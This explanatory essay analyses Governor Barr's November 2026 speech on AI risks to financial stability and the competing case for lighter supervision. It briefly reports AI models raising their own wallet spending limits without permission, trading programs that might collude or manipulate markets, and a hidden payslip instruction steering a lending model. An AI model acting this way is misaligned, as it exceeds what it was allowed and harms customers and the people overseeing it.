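# Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr's November 2026 speech on AI and financial stability

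## The speech, the speaker and what financial stability means

On 16 November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed, the country's central bank), gave a speech in Milan about how artificial intelligence could destabilise banks and markets. He delivered *Some Potential Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) at the seventh ACM International Conference on AI in Finance, a research meeting named after the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists.

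*Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (Reuters, 2026) listed the dangers Barr named. Traders who rely on AI models might all move the same way at once. Trading programs that teach themselves might manipulate markets. A bank might not be able to tell whether a customer had authorised the software trying to use their account, and even authorised software might speed up a bank run. Attackers using AI, or AI systems outside anyone's control, might exploit weak points in the financial system. Barr's prepared text didn't discuss monetary policy or the economic outlook, which are what investors usually look for in a Fed governor's speech. A few hours later, Fed chairman Kevin Warsh was due to open a conference in San Francisco on what AI means for productivity and jobs.

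### What a governor can do

Barr, a Biden-era appointee, was the Fed's vice chair for supervision until early 2025. The vice chair for supervision is the Board member who leads the oversight of banks and recommends new rules for them. In January 2025 Barr announced that he would give up the post by the end of February, citing the risk of a dispute over it, but would stay on as a governor, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). The same article mentioned Michelle Bowman as a possible successor and described her as an open critic of some of Barr's policies. Bowman got the job, and in May 2026 she addressed a government roundtable as vice chair for supervision (Bowman, *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, 2026).

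So Barr spoke in Milan as someone who votes on bank rules but no longer prepares them. The Board has seven seats with one vote each, and its members also vote on interest rates. The Board ordinarily has to publish a proposal, take public comments and vote before it can change a bank rule, so a speech alone does not change one. In an earlier speech on AI, Barr gave the usual disclaimer that the views were his own and not necessarily those of his colleagues.

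The Fed supervises banks, but the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission are mainly responsible for policing traders. Barr's warning that trading programs could learn to manipulate prices is therefore largely about conduct the Fed does not police. He can still raise the concern publicly and let banks know what at least one voter on the Board is likely to ask about.

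### Stability, runs and agents

Financial stability is the ability of banks and markets to keep lending, processing payments and trading during a shock. The financial system can remain stable even if share prices fall sharply or a badly run bank fails, as long as wages still reach people's accounts and sound businesses can still borrow.

Since nobody can predict most shocks, the Fed concentrates on weaknesses that would make a shock worse. Its twice-yearly Financial Stability Report groups them into four categories: high asset prices, borrowing by households and businesses, borrowing by financial firms, and the risk that those who fund banks and investment funds will suddenly want their money back. *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026), a summary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gave the readings for November 2026. Prices in most markets were near the top of their historical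 range, and hedge funds' borrowing relative to their own money was the highest since the data began in 2013. But household and business debt and the risk of sudden withdrawals were moderate, and the Fed judged the banks sound overall. Barr was describing threats to a system that the Fed considered fairly healthy, despite some expensive assets and heavily indebted funds.

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one firm or market spreads and disrupts the whole financial system. Trouble can spread through direct losses, when a failed firm does not repay its debts. It can also spread through prices, when a firm in trouble sells assets in a hurry and drives down the value of the same assets held by others. And it can spread through fear alone, when customers of a healthy bank see a similar bank fail and rush to withdraw their money.

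In a bank run, many depositors withdraw their money at once because each fears that the bank will fail or run out of cash. A run can bring down even a bank whose loans are good, as a small example with invented figures shows.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It has lent out $88 million and keeps $20 million in liquid assets, meaning cash and securities it can sell quickly at little loss. The bank is solvent, because its assets exceed what it owes by $8 million. Now suppose it can sell its loans at short notice for only 80 cents on the dollar.

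- If depositors withdraw $20 million, the bank pays them from its liquid assets and loses nothing.
- If they withdraw $40 million, it has to raise another $20 million by selling loans worth $25 million. That costs it $5 million, and it survives with $3 million to spare.
- If they withdraw more than $52 million, the losses on hurried sales use up the whole $8 million, and the bank can no longer repay everyone.

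A depositor should therefore stay if they expect few others to leave, and withdraw first if they expect most others to leave. Either expectation can prove correct for the same bank with the same loans. If the bank had held $40 million in liquid assets and lent out only $68 million, the breaking point would have been $72 million of withdrawals. It would also have earned less, because loans pay more than cash.

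Real banks have defences that this one lacks. Deposit insurance gives most households no reason to run, and a central bank can lend to a bank against its good loans so that the bank doesn't have to sell them cheaply. But arranging central bank lending takes time, and Barr's worry about AI concerns that delay.

That worry depends on a distinction between generative AI and AI agents. Generative AI, such as the large language model behind ChatGPT, produces text, code or other content. An AI agent takes actions for a user, such as moving money. Most current agents contain a language model, so they differ from chatbots less in their technology than in what users allow them to do. If a customer asks where savings earn the most, a chatbot names a bank, and the customer still has to open the account. An agent with access to the customer's money can open the account, make the transfer and check for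 a better rate the next day without being asked.

According to 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), a Chinese report of the speech, Barr drew this contrast between customers, who used to make transfers themselves, and agents, which could spot a better rate or a sign of market trouble at once and move the money on their own. A run might then unfold within minutes. In the example above, the bank would have the same loans and cash, but such agents would leave it less time to find a lender before it started selling.

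### The four speeches

Barr opened his speech in Milan by calling it his fourth in the past year devoted exclusively to AI. Judging by titles and dates, the other three were probably those he gave in Singapore, New York and New Haven, though they don't quite fit his description.

Barr (2025) gave the speech *AI and Central Banking* at a financial technology festival in Singapore on 11 November 2025. He said that finance was adopting AI quickly and would have to manage the risks with care. He also urged central banks to speed up their own use of AI, and said the Fed was already using generative AI to translate old computer code.

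In his New York speech on 17 February 2026, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) described three possible futures: gradual adoption, a "jobless boom" in which AI displaces workers very fast, and a stall in which AI falls short of expectations. He thought the evidence at the time looked most like gradual adoption.

Barr gave the speech *Artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026) at Yale University in New Haven on 12 November 2026, four days before his Milan speech. He began by recalling the scenarios from a speech earlier in the year, presumably the one in New York.

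The fit is loose because the Singapore speech came 370 days before the one in Milan, slightly more than a year, and the New York speech was not exclusively about AI, as it opened with several paragraphs on employment, inflation and interest rates. The alternatives fit worse. Barr discussed AI and jobs in Detroit on 29 September 2026, according to *Barr: 'now is the time' to prepare for AI-driven job losses* (Campbell, 2026) in *American Banker*, but the Fed lists that appearance as a *Speech by Governor Barr on economic conditions and monetary policy* (2026). A speech in May 2026 dealt with the financial health of bank customers and touched on AI, according to *US banks using AI to varying degrees to help vulnerable customers* (Roland, 2026). Three more speeches with AI in their titles are too early, dating from February, April and May 2025.

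Barr's Milan speech repeated parts of one he had given in Singapore a year earlier. Reuters quoted him on the difficulty of making AI models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable", the same words he had used in Singapore. He also repeated his warning about collusion and manipulation by trading programs. In New York he had added that if AI disappointed, the main risk would shift from the labour market to the financial sector, as it did when American railroads overbuilt in the nineteenth century.

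By contrast, Barr did not mention bank runs or cyberattacks in the Singapore speech, and he described agents only as something large institutions were trying out in their own financial models. Within a year, he was discussing the use of agents by banks' customers and by people attacking the banks.

### What the 87% measures

On Friday 13 November, three days before Barr's speech in Milan, the Fed released its latest Financial Stability Report. In the report, 87% of the contacts the Fed surveyed cited AI as a salient risk to the financial system. Reuters presented Barr's speech as building on that finding.

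These contacts are outside professionals whom Fed staff question for each report. Most work at securities dealers, investment funds and advisory firms, and some are academics, so they are not a sample of the public or of banks. Staff ask them about threats to US financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months, according to 赵 (2026), in *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险*. 汇通财经's *美联储最新调查预警：AI成为金融体系头号风险* (2026) reported that the answers were in by 28 October.

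The group surveyed was small, very likely 23 people. According to *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, 87% of contacts named AI, 52% named a broad fall in the price of risky assets, 48% named higher long-term interest rates, and 43% each named cyberattacks and the sustainability of government debt. If every percentage is a simple head count rounded to the nearest whole number, the smallest group that could produce all of these figures is 23 people, 20 of whom named AI. The next possible size is 46, but past rounds have had roughly two dozen respondents. In a group of 23, one person changing their answer would move the result by more than four percentage points.

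Even so, the share naming AI rose from 50% in the previous survey, published in May 2026, to 87%, which is too large a rise to put down to one or two people. The group's membership must have changed at least slightly between the two surveys, because 23 people cannot split evenly. In the survey for the Fed's November 2025 Financial Stability Report, the nearest figure was 30%, but that covered only a turn in investors' sentiment about AI, and a narrower item will attract fewer mentions. The rise from 50% to 87% is therefore better evidence of growing alarm than the rise from 30%.

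In the survey, contacts name the risks that worry them, and the Fed counts the mentions. The count doesn't measure how likely a risk is or how much damage it would do. Contacts seem to have judged severity separately, since they named AI most often but thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could have the worst consequences, as 樊 reported.

"AI" is also a broad category. The 87% includes both contacts who fear hackers using AI and those who just think technology shares are overpriced. According to Reuters, the contacts worried about cyberattacks, the complicated financing behind AI projects, and a slowdown in AI earnings that might drag down the whole stock market. The dangers Barr added himself included herding by AI traders, AI systems teaching themselves to manipulate markets, and bank runs driven by AI agents. The survey gives some support to his concern about cyberattacks,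 but he needs different evidence for the dangers he added.

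## Barr's case: use AI, but with safeguards in place

Barr supports using AI in finance. In Milan he said that it could improve access to financial services and make them more efficient, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reported that he also thought it could raise productivity and living standards over time. But Charles (2026), in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*, an article for the conservative American site Townhall, quoted him as saying that AI in financial services "can only succeed long term with appropriate guardrails".

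AI could widen access to credit by making lending decisions cheaper. Checking an application for a $500 loan can cost a bank nearly as much as checking one for $5,000, so small loans are often not worth offering. They might become worthwhile if software did most of the checking. Software might also assess people who have never borrowed by looking at how reliably they pay their rent. As for efficiency, Barr had pointed to text analysis, fraud detection and customer service in his Singapore speech, according to a summary titled *Fed Governor Says Central Banks Must Keep Pace*.

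Barr makes the benefits of AI depend on the safeguards, which is a stronger condition than the usual advice to balance benefits against risks. Suppose a customer's AI agent sends $3,000 to the wrong person. She insists she never approved the payment, the bank's records show a normal login, and nobody can prove what happened. Either she or the bank loses the money. After enough disputes like this, banks might block all agents, even those that work well, and customers might stop trusting them.

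Banks have their own reasons to prevent such losses, but a regulator may still need to press them, partly because of competition. In a February 2025 speech, Barr warned that competition might push all institutions, including regulated ones, to adopt generative AI more aggressively, according to regreport.info's *Fed top supervisor urges approach of ‘agility, flexibility’ by regulators* (2025). A bank that makes customers confirm every transfer may lose them to a rival that doesn't, so it might not want to add the step first, even if it would prefer that all banks did.

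In the same speech, Barr expected firms that aren't banks to move faster and take more risk with AI, which could shift lending and other business to less regulated parts of finance. This complicates his case, because safeguards that apply only to banks could speed up that shift.

### The evidence behind each risk

Barr named at least seven risks in Milan, and he had much better support for some than for others.

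| Risk | Support from Barr |
|---|---|
| AI agents try to act in customers' accounts, and banks can't check whether the customers agreed. | Major banks have reported it. |
| AI companies' borrowing and other commitments could magnify losses if their investments lose value. | It is visible in company finances. The Fed put commitments outside the balance sheet at up to $3 trillion or more. |
| Agents could speed up a bank run. | It is possible, but Barr cited no such run. |
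| Traders relying on similar AI models could all react in the same way. | It is possible, but Barr said generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. |
| Trading programs could collude or manipulate prices. | It is possible, but Reuters reported no example from Barr. |
| Attackers using AI, or agents outside anyone's control, could exploit weak points in the financial system. | Reuters reported no example from Barr. |
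| AI could reinforce bias in consumer lending. | Reuters reported no example from Barr. |

Barr's best evidence is that agents were attempting to act in customers' accounts "without the bank being able to verify" that they were authentic, had consent and were following the customer's instructions. 金融界 called the agents' actions unauthorised, and the headline on Charles's article also refers to access without permission. Barr did not go that far, and some of those customers may have given an agent their password and told it exactly what to do.

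Charles noted that Barr did not name the banks, and Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026), a post on a small blog, pointed out that he did not say how many accounts were affected. The banks' reports are therefore good evidence that their checks don't work well on agents, but they don't show how often agents act against customers' wishes and have little bearing on whether agents would cause a run.

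The borrowing is easier to measure, but large commitments don't necessarily lead to losses. EconoTimes reported that Barr said he was less concerned about direct losses because the debt behind the investment boom was still limited. For most of the other risks, he described how harm could occur but didn't show that it had. Acting early can still make sense, because a bank can't redesign its login system in the middle of a run. But his explanations don't show how likely each risk is, and so how much a bank should spend to prevent it.

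### What a loan decision requires

Barr also thinks that current AI is poorly suited to finance. As he said earlier in Singapore, developers struggle to make models controllable, precise about numbers and law, explainable and replicable. A bank would want all of these properties if, for example, a loan application contained invented figures.

Suppose a bank lets a language model decide who gets a loan. Ana asks for $20,000 to buy a car, repaid over five years at 8% interest. Her monthly payment would be $406. Her income is $3,000 a month, and she already pays $860 a month on other debts. The bank limits debt payments to 43% of income, which for Ana is $1,290. The new loan would bring her total payments to $1,266, so the bank should approve it.

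Numerical precision matters because Ana is close to the limit. If the model calculates the new payment as $435, which is $29 too high, her total becomes $1,295 and the bank turns her down instead of approving her.

The model also has to apply the law exactly. Suppose $500 of Ana's monthly income is public assistance. US law forbids lenders from refusing people because their income comes from public assistance. A model that applies the law only roughly might exclude the $500 as unreliable. Ana's income would then be $2,500 and her limit $1,075, so the bank would refuse her, and this refusal would be illegal.

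Control means that the bank decides what the model does. Language models sometimes follow instructions they find in documents, so a dishonest applicant could hide an instruction in a payslip to approve the loan. If the model followed it, the bank would no longer control the lending decision.

Without explainability, Ana can't find out what went wrong. US lenders have to give the main reasons for turning someone down, but a language model can write a convincing reason, such as a short credit history, even when the real cause was the arithmetic mistake. Ana might then spend a year building her credit history unnecessarily.

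The right level of explanation also depends on who is asking and how much is at stake. ACPR (2020), the French banking and insurance supervisor, set out four levels: observation, justification, approximation and replication. Ana needs a justification, meaning the reason for her own result. An auditor checking the whole system may need replication, which requires enough detail to reproduce the model's results and test whether it works correctly.

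A decision is replicable if the same application gets the same answer each time. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a bank using one might approve Ana's application on Monday and refuse the same application on Tuesday. If she complained, a supervisor who reran her application might not reproduce the refusal. The bank can turn off most of the randomness and keep using one version of the model, but the supplier may later withdraw that version.

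All these failures are most serious when a language model makes the whole decision. A bank could instead have the model read Ana's documents and pass the figures to an ordinary program, which would calculate the payment and apply the 43% rule. That program would give the same answer every time and could show each step of its calculation. The main remaining danger would be the model misreading the payslip, and an employee could check the figures against it.

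Lenders have used AI in more limited ways for decades. In Singapore, Barr (2025) recalled that Fed Governor Susan Phillips had mentioned its use in consumer lending in a 1997 speech. His criticism is therefore a good argument against letting a general-purpose model make whole lending decisions, but a weaker one against using AI in lending at all. Human loan officers are inconsistent too, but each handles only a small share of a bank's applications, while a faulty model could affect every application.

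### Bias in consumer lending

Barr wants to reduce the risk that AI "reinforces biases in consumer lending", Reuters reported. The word "reinforces" suggests that the bias predates the AI. If a bank's loan officers used to refuse too many people from one district, a model trained on their decisions learns to do the same. The people the bank refuses never get the chance to repay, so its records don't show that the refusals were mistakes.

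Removing ethnicity or sex from the data doesn't solve this, because other details can stand in for them. *Explainable AI in Finance*, a report by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, gave examples from insurance. Postcodes can indicate ethnicity or social class, and what people buy can indicate their sex or ethnicity. Lenders can see much of the same information.

AI can also make bias easier to find. A bank can run thousands of applications through a model twice, changing only the postcode, and compare the results. It can't do that with a loan officer, who would notice the repeated applications. The test is only reliable if the model gives consistent answers, so Barr's demand for replicable models would help too.

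Biased lending is mainly a consumer protection problem, because most of the harm falls on the people a bank refuses or overcharges. A bank that wrongly turns down 1,000 good borrowers loses out on interest, but it takes no losses on those loans, its depositors have no reason to leave, and it doesn't have to sell assets in a hurry. Approving too many people who can't repay is a bigger risk to financial stability. If many lenders used the same model and it made that mistake, they would all take losses at about the same time.

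Barr seems to separate the two similarly. In the remarks Reuters quoted, he linked systemic risk to AI in financial markets but not to lending. Bias still matters to his case, because a model that unfairly refuses people reduces the access to finance he hopes AI will widen.

### The four safeguards

Barr said the incidents in customers' accounts showed the need for four safeguards: strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. In the sentence Charles quoted, Barr did not say who should build these safeguards. Press reports of the speech mention no proposed rule or deadline.

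Authentication establishes who or what is asking for access. Speakers at a June 2026 banking conference pointed out that banks designed their checks for people, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. An agent that has the customer's password can look just like the customer. A stricter system might give each agent its own credentials, so the bank would know what the agent is and whom it acts for.

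No bank could build such a system alone, because the companies that make agents would have to design them to identify themselves. Card networks have started building such systems. Mastercard's Agent Pay, for example, lets approved agents make card payments, American Banker reported. Barr's phrase "strict authentication" leaves open who would approve agents for bank accounts and whether a bank could refuse an approved agent.

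Explicit consent helps when a bank knows which agent it is dealing with but not whether the customer wants a particular transfer. A customer who tells her agent to keep her savings wherever they earn the most may not have agreed to let it move $30,000 tonight to a bank she has never heard of. Her bank could first ask her to confirm the amount and the recipient. The agent's developer would have to make sure that the agent waited for her answer.

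Each confirmation makes the agent less convenient, and people who get too many requests may start approving them without reading them. The customer could instead agree in advance to a limited set of transfers, such as up to $5,000 a month to insured accounts in her own name. It isn't clear whether Barr would consider that specific enough.

It is also unclear who should pay when an agent makes a payment the customer didn't agree to. US law generally limits what customers lose through unauthorised electronic payments. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, has argued that the limit may not apply when a customer has given an agent their card or payment credentials. Its members would benefit from that reading, because they would bear less of the losses. But if the association is right, an agent's mistake could cost a customer a lot of money.

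Technical limits restrict what an agent can do even when it has the right credentials. A bank might let agents see balances but not move money, cap daily transfers, or hold the first payment to any new recipient for a day. The bank can enforce these limits on its own systems regardless of what the agent tries. Limits that an agent can change offer less protection. Charles reported that nine out of ten AI models were able to raise their own spending limits on cryptocurrency wallets from the company Circle without human permission. Those were not bank accounts, but the result is a good reason to keep the controls where agents can't change them.

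Barr's last safeguard combines rules with values. A rule is a precise instruction, such as never paying a new recipient without confirmation. A value is a broader aim, such as protecting the customer's savings. Rules are easier to test, but nobody can write one for every situation. An agent that follows the rule "choose the highest interest rate" might put someone's savings in an account without deposit insurance. It might avoid this if it also considered the safety of the savings. But a supervisor can't easily check whether an agent will apply values well.

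Banks can write rules for their own agents and choose which models to use, but the values of a customer's agent depend mostly on how its developer trained it. The Fed supervises banks and has no similar authority over the developers of customers' agents, so it could do less to enforce this safeguard than the others.

There is also a conflict over whose interests those values should serve. Barr wants agents to follow customers' instructions, and in a run the safest choice for a customer with uninsured savings is often to withdraw them early. An authentic agent could therefore do exactly what its owner wants, with the owner's consent, and still make the run worse. Caps and delays could slow such a run, but they would keep customers from their money when they most want it. Barr's safeguards are better suited to preventing account misuse than to preventing a run by agents that work as intended.

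The safeguards also do little about several of the other risks Barr raised. Criminals won't build consent checks into the agents they use for attacks, and stricter logins won't stop investors from lending too much to AI companies. For the lending risk, Barr separately advised banks to keep monitoring their exposure to trading partners with large AI investments, EconoTimes reported.

### From scenarios to safeguards

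Barr's warnings about AI became more specific between early 2025 and late 2026. In *Artificial intelligence*, a speech to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York on 18 February 2025, Barr (2025) described two hypothetical futures, one in which AI mostly helped people do their existing work better and another in which it transformed the economy. Barr, then in his last days as vice chair for supervision, urged regulators to be agile and flexible in dealing with AI.

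Barr thought AI's short-term potential was overhyped, according to Fitzgerald (2025). In the Federal Reserve's text of the speech, he described companies as using generative AI only for some business functions. His warnings about markets were mostly about what might happen once AI was widely used. He said that AI agents told to maximise profit might all settle on manipulating the market together, feeding bubbles and crashes, as regreport.info reported.

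Two months later, Barr turned to a less speculative threat. In *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, Barr (2025) warned that criminals could use AI to copy a person's whole identity, where a forger could once copy only a signature. Such impersonation makes the safeguards he later proposed harder to build. For example, a bank that phones a customer to ask whether she approved her agent's transfer must also verify that the voice is hers.

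By November 2025, Barr was also worried about regulators. On a panel in Singapore that month, he said the United States might "let that pendulum swing too far" and lower its guardrails in a way that created too much risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025). He also said regulators had to balance innovation against stability if AI was to support long-term growth, which is close to the argument he made in Milan a year later.

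In Milan, Barr cited AI agents that banks had already found in customers' accounts, and he named specific safeguards against them. His warning about trading had changed much less since his New York speech 21 months earlier. He still described autonomous trading by generative AI as not yet widespread.

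## The case for flexible supervision that lets banks adopt AI

Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, also wants banks to use AI responsibly, but she worries more that supervisors will discourage them from using it at all. In November 2024, before she took the post, Bowman said regulators "need not rush to regulate" AI. In April 2026 the Fed and two other agencies rewrote their main guidance on the models banks use and left out generative AI and AI agents.

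Her approach relies more on supervision than on regulation. A regulation sets the same requirement for every bank it covers and is slow to change. In supervision, examiners look at how a particular bank runs and tell it what to fix. They can ask a lot of a bank that lets AI approve loans and very little of one that uses it to summarise reports.

### Why supervisors might hold back

Bowman pointed out in 2024 that a bank using AI still has to follow existing rules on fair lending, cybersecurity, data privacy and outside suppliers. If a bank illegally refuses an applicant because part of her income is public assistance, it breaks the same law whether a loan officer or a language model made the decision, and a supervisor can act without any rule about AI. Bowman therefore wants regulators to start with a "gap analysis", comparing the risks with the existing rules to see whether anything is missing.

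This argument is persuasive for harms that a bank does to its own customers, but less so for the market dangers Barr described, because trading firms could all obey the law and still sell the same assets at the same time. Existing law is also unclear about who pays when a customer's agent makes a mistake. A thorough gap analysis would probably reveal both problems.

Detailed rules also go out of date. Bowman thought that even defining AI was difficult. A detailed definition could soon be obsolete, while a broad one might lead regulators to treat very different uses alike. For example, a rule written for chatbots might not cover agents that move money, but a rule for all AI would also apply to a bank's spam filter. Bowman's answer was "technology agnosticism", which means judging a tool by what the bank uses it for and what could go wrong. An AI summary that an employee checks needs less scrutiny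 than an AI decision on a mortgage.

The objection applies mainly to detailed rules. The guidance the agencies replaced in April had lasted fifteen years, largely because it stated general principles. Barr's safeguards, such as consent and limits on what AI agents can do, are also fairly general. They would become outdated only if regulators turned them into technical specifications. For example, a rule requiring a phone call to confirm each transfer would offer less protection as criminals learned to copy voices.

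Heavy requirements fall hardest on small banks. Bowman said in her 2026 speech that these banks may lack the resources of larger ones but still have to offer customers modern technology. If checking an AI tool properly costs $150,000 a year, that is 5% of the profit of a bank that earns $3 million, but only 0.005% for a bank that earns $3 billion. The small bank is much more likely to give up on the tool, even if it would have worked equally well there.

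The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already acted on a similar concern. According to *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, it confirmed that community banks did not have to validate their models every year. Examiners would not criticise a bank just for how often it validated them, provided its approach suited its risks.

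The argument's last step is that doing without AI is also risky. In December 2025 the OCC warned that too little investment in new technology "may present material risks to long-term bank performance", according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). A bank that falls behind may lose customers and income gradually, and examiners will have no single failed model to identify as the cause.

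Bowman's main example in 2024 was fraud. US authorities received more than 15,000 reports of cheque fraud between February and August 2023, covering $688 million in actual and attempted transactions. Bowman contrasted the slow official response with the US Treasury's fraud detection tools, which included machine learning and had helped prevent or recover over $4 billion in a year. Identifying Treasury cheque fraud accounted for $1 billion of that.

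Those figures are a good reason to use AI against fraud, but they don't show that bank supervision was holding back its use. The $4 billion came from government payments, and the tools included more than AI. Many fraud detection systems are neither generative nor agentic, so the revised guidance still covers them. Bowman's speeches don't include an example of a bank that wanted to use a tool, could have managed the risk and gave up because of its examiners, which would be better evidence for her case.

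The cyber defence argument depends more on recent AI. The OCC reported in May 2026 that AI was making attacks on banks faster and more sophisticated but could also help banks defend themselves, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026). Bowman made the same point about Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws. During a long approval process, criminals could exploit weaknesses that a bank might otherwise have found first. Bowman said banks of all sizes had told regulators they were concerned about access to Mythos.

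Strict rules for banks could also push activity to firms that bank supervisors don't oversee. The risk could still return to the banks, for example through loans to those firms, so Bowman called the result of an overly conservative approach a "façade of safety". Barr made a similar prediction about where the riskier uses of AI would go. Bowman sees this as a reason to keep requirements on banks light. It could equally justify supervising the other firms more closely, but the Fed mostly can't do that by itself.

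### What the agencies changed in April 2026

In model risk guidance, supervisors set out how banks should test, document and monitor the models they use. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the first version to cover the whole life of a model, *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in 2011. It defined a model as a method that uses statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn data into numerical estimates.

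Such estimates can go wrong because the model is faulty or because the bank uses a sound model for the wrong purpose. Suppose a bank has made $500 million of car loans, and its model predicts that 2% of them will default. The bank prepares for $10 million of bad loans, but 5% default, leaving it with $25 million. The model may have contained a mistake, or the bank may have built it for people with salaries and then used it for the self-employed.

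The 2011 guidance relied on "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in its approval and have enough influence to get it changed. Before relying on the car loan model, the bank would have such people examine the model's design and data. Once the model was in use, they would keep comparing its predictions with actual defaults. The bank would also document the model well enough for a newcomer to understand how it worked and where it was unreliable. These expectations also applied to models bought from suppliers.

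The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), kept effective challenge and most of the testing methods but changed who should follow them, how strictly, and for which technology.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All banks the Fed supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
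| Reviews | At least once a year for each model | No fixed interval |
| List of models | Banks should keep one, including recently retired models | Keeping a list is common practice |
| Technology | Any method that fits the definition of a model | Generative and agentic AI excluded, other AI included |

The agencies also wrote that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they added that they may still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. If the bank in the example stopped checking its predictions, an examiner could not criticise it merely for departing from the guidance, but would have to show that the neglect had led to such a violation or practice.

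The size threshold is also a big change. The Fed and the OCC had none before, and the FDIC's was $1 billion when it adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. A smaller bank may still need the new guidance if it relies heavily on complex models or does business unusual for a community bank.

### Room to experiment, or a gap

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in a single footnote, calling these models "novel and rapidly evolving". Ten days later, Bowman gave a further reason, saying that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technology might need a different approach. She expected banks to rely on their other risk management practices in the meantime.

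The banks welcomed this as room to experiment. Rob Nichols, who heads the American Bankers Association, said that supervisors had often judged AI under guidance that predated generative AI, which created uncertainty and "adversely impacted banks' ability to innovate", as the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. The association has an interest here, since the banks it represents would save effort, but the old methods do fit language models badly. A bank can compare a predicted default rate with the actual one, but when a language model drafts a reply to a complaint, there is no single correct letter to compare it with, and a small change in the complaint may produce quite a different reply. Under the old procedure, a bank might have produced a lot of documentation and still learned little about whether the letters were any good.

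The American Banker commentary *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* described the old guidance as a defence against bad models and said the new guidance also recognised the risk of not using models. It interpreted the exclusion as a sign that the technology was changing too fast for a fixed framework. As its title suggests, it still argued that banks had to govern these tools.

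Others saw a gap in the new guidance, which left many concerns about AI, especially agents, "for bankers to sort out themselves", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. For example, the guidance covers an ordinary statistical model that a large bank uses to estimate a borrower's chance of default, but not a language model that reads the application to make the same estimate. The language model is probably harder to explain and test, and a mistake in either could cost the bank the same amount.

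This is also hard to reconcile with Bowman's technology agnosticism. By her principle, supervisors should look at what the estimate is used for, and here both models help decide who gets a loan. The agencies could have excluded only low-risk uses, such as drafting letters, but they excluded a type of technology instead.

The legal gap is narrower than it looks, though, because excluded tools remain subject to the risk management expectations that apply to banks in general, as Sullivan & Cromwell advised. Under the footnote, banks are to use their own risk management practices to choose suitable controls. But banks and examiners lost a shared, detailed account of good controls. If Nichols's complaint was about uncertainty, the exclusion may have replaced one kind with another, since one bank might test its lending agent for six months and another for a week, and both could believe they had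 done enough.

When the agencies issued the guidance, they planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, Sullivan & Cromwell noted.

### How supervisors have filled the space

Examiners kept asking about AI after April. By June 2026 they had begun to raise it in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, six people familiar with the matter said regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

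Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners could use existing tools to make sure that banks' AI systems operate safely. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, wanted something more specific. In September their umbrella group published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

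The OCC followed on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at the generative and agentic AI that the April guidance had left out. Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) called AI "Super Intelligence". Examiners are to look at what a bank allows an agent to do, who is accountable for it, and whether the bank could contain a failure while keeping essential services running. Agents that could do more harm may need tighter limits on their actions, more human oversight and more independent testing.

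The framework comes much closer to Bowman's principle than the April footnote did. The OCC pointed out that a simple agent with permission to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. It told examiners to adjust their work to the size of the bank and not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. It also expects to revise the framework regularly, which partly addresses the concern that rules go out of date.

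The framework is still far from a set of required safeguards. It doesn't establish supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It also deals with AI that banks use themselves, while the best-documented problem Barr raised was with agents acting in customers' accounts. Those agents may belong to the customer or to someone else, so better testing of a bank's own models would do little about them.

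### Where other officials stand

Bowman's position allows for safeguards. In 2024 she acknowledged that regulators could also be too permissive, and that AI without proper management could harm customers. In her July speech *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion* (Bowman, 2026), she said supervisors should set clear expectations and "not micromanage individual business decisions", but she wanted banks to innovate "within appropriate guardrails". Barr also thinks AI in finance needs "guardrails".

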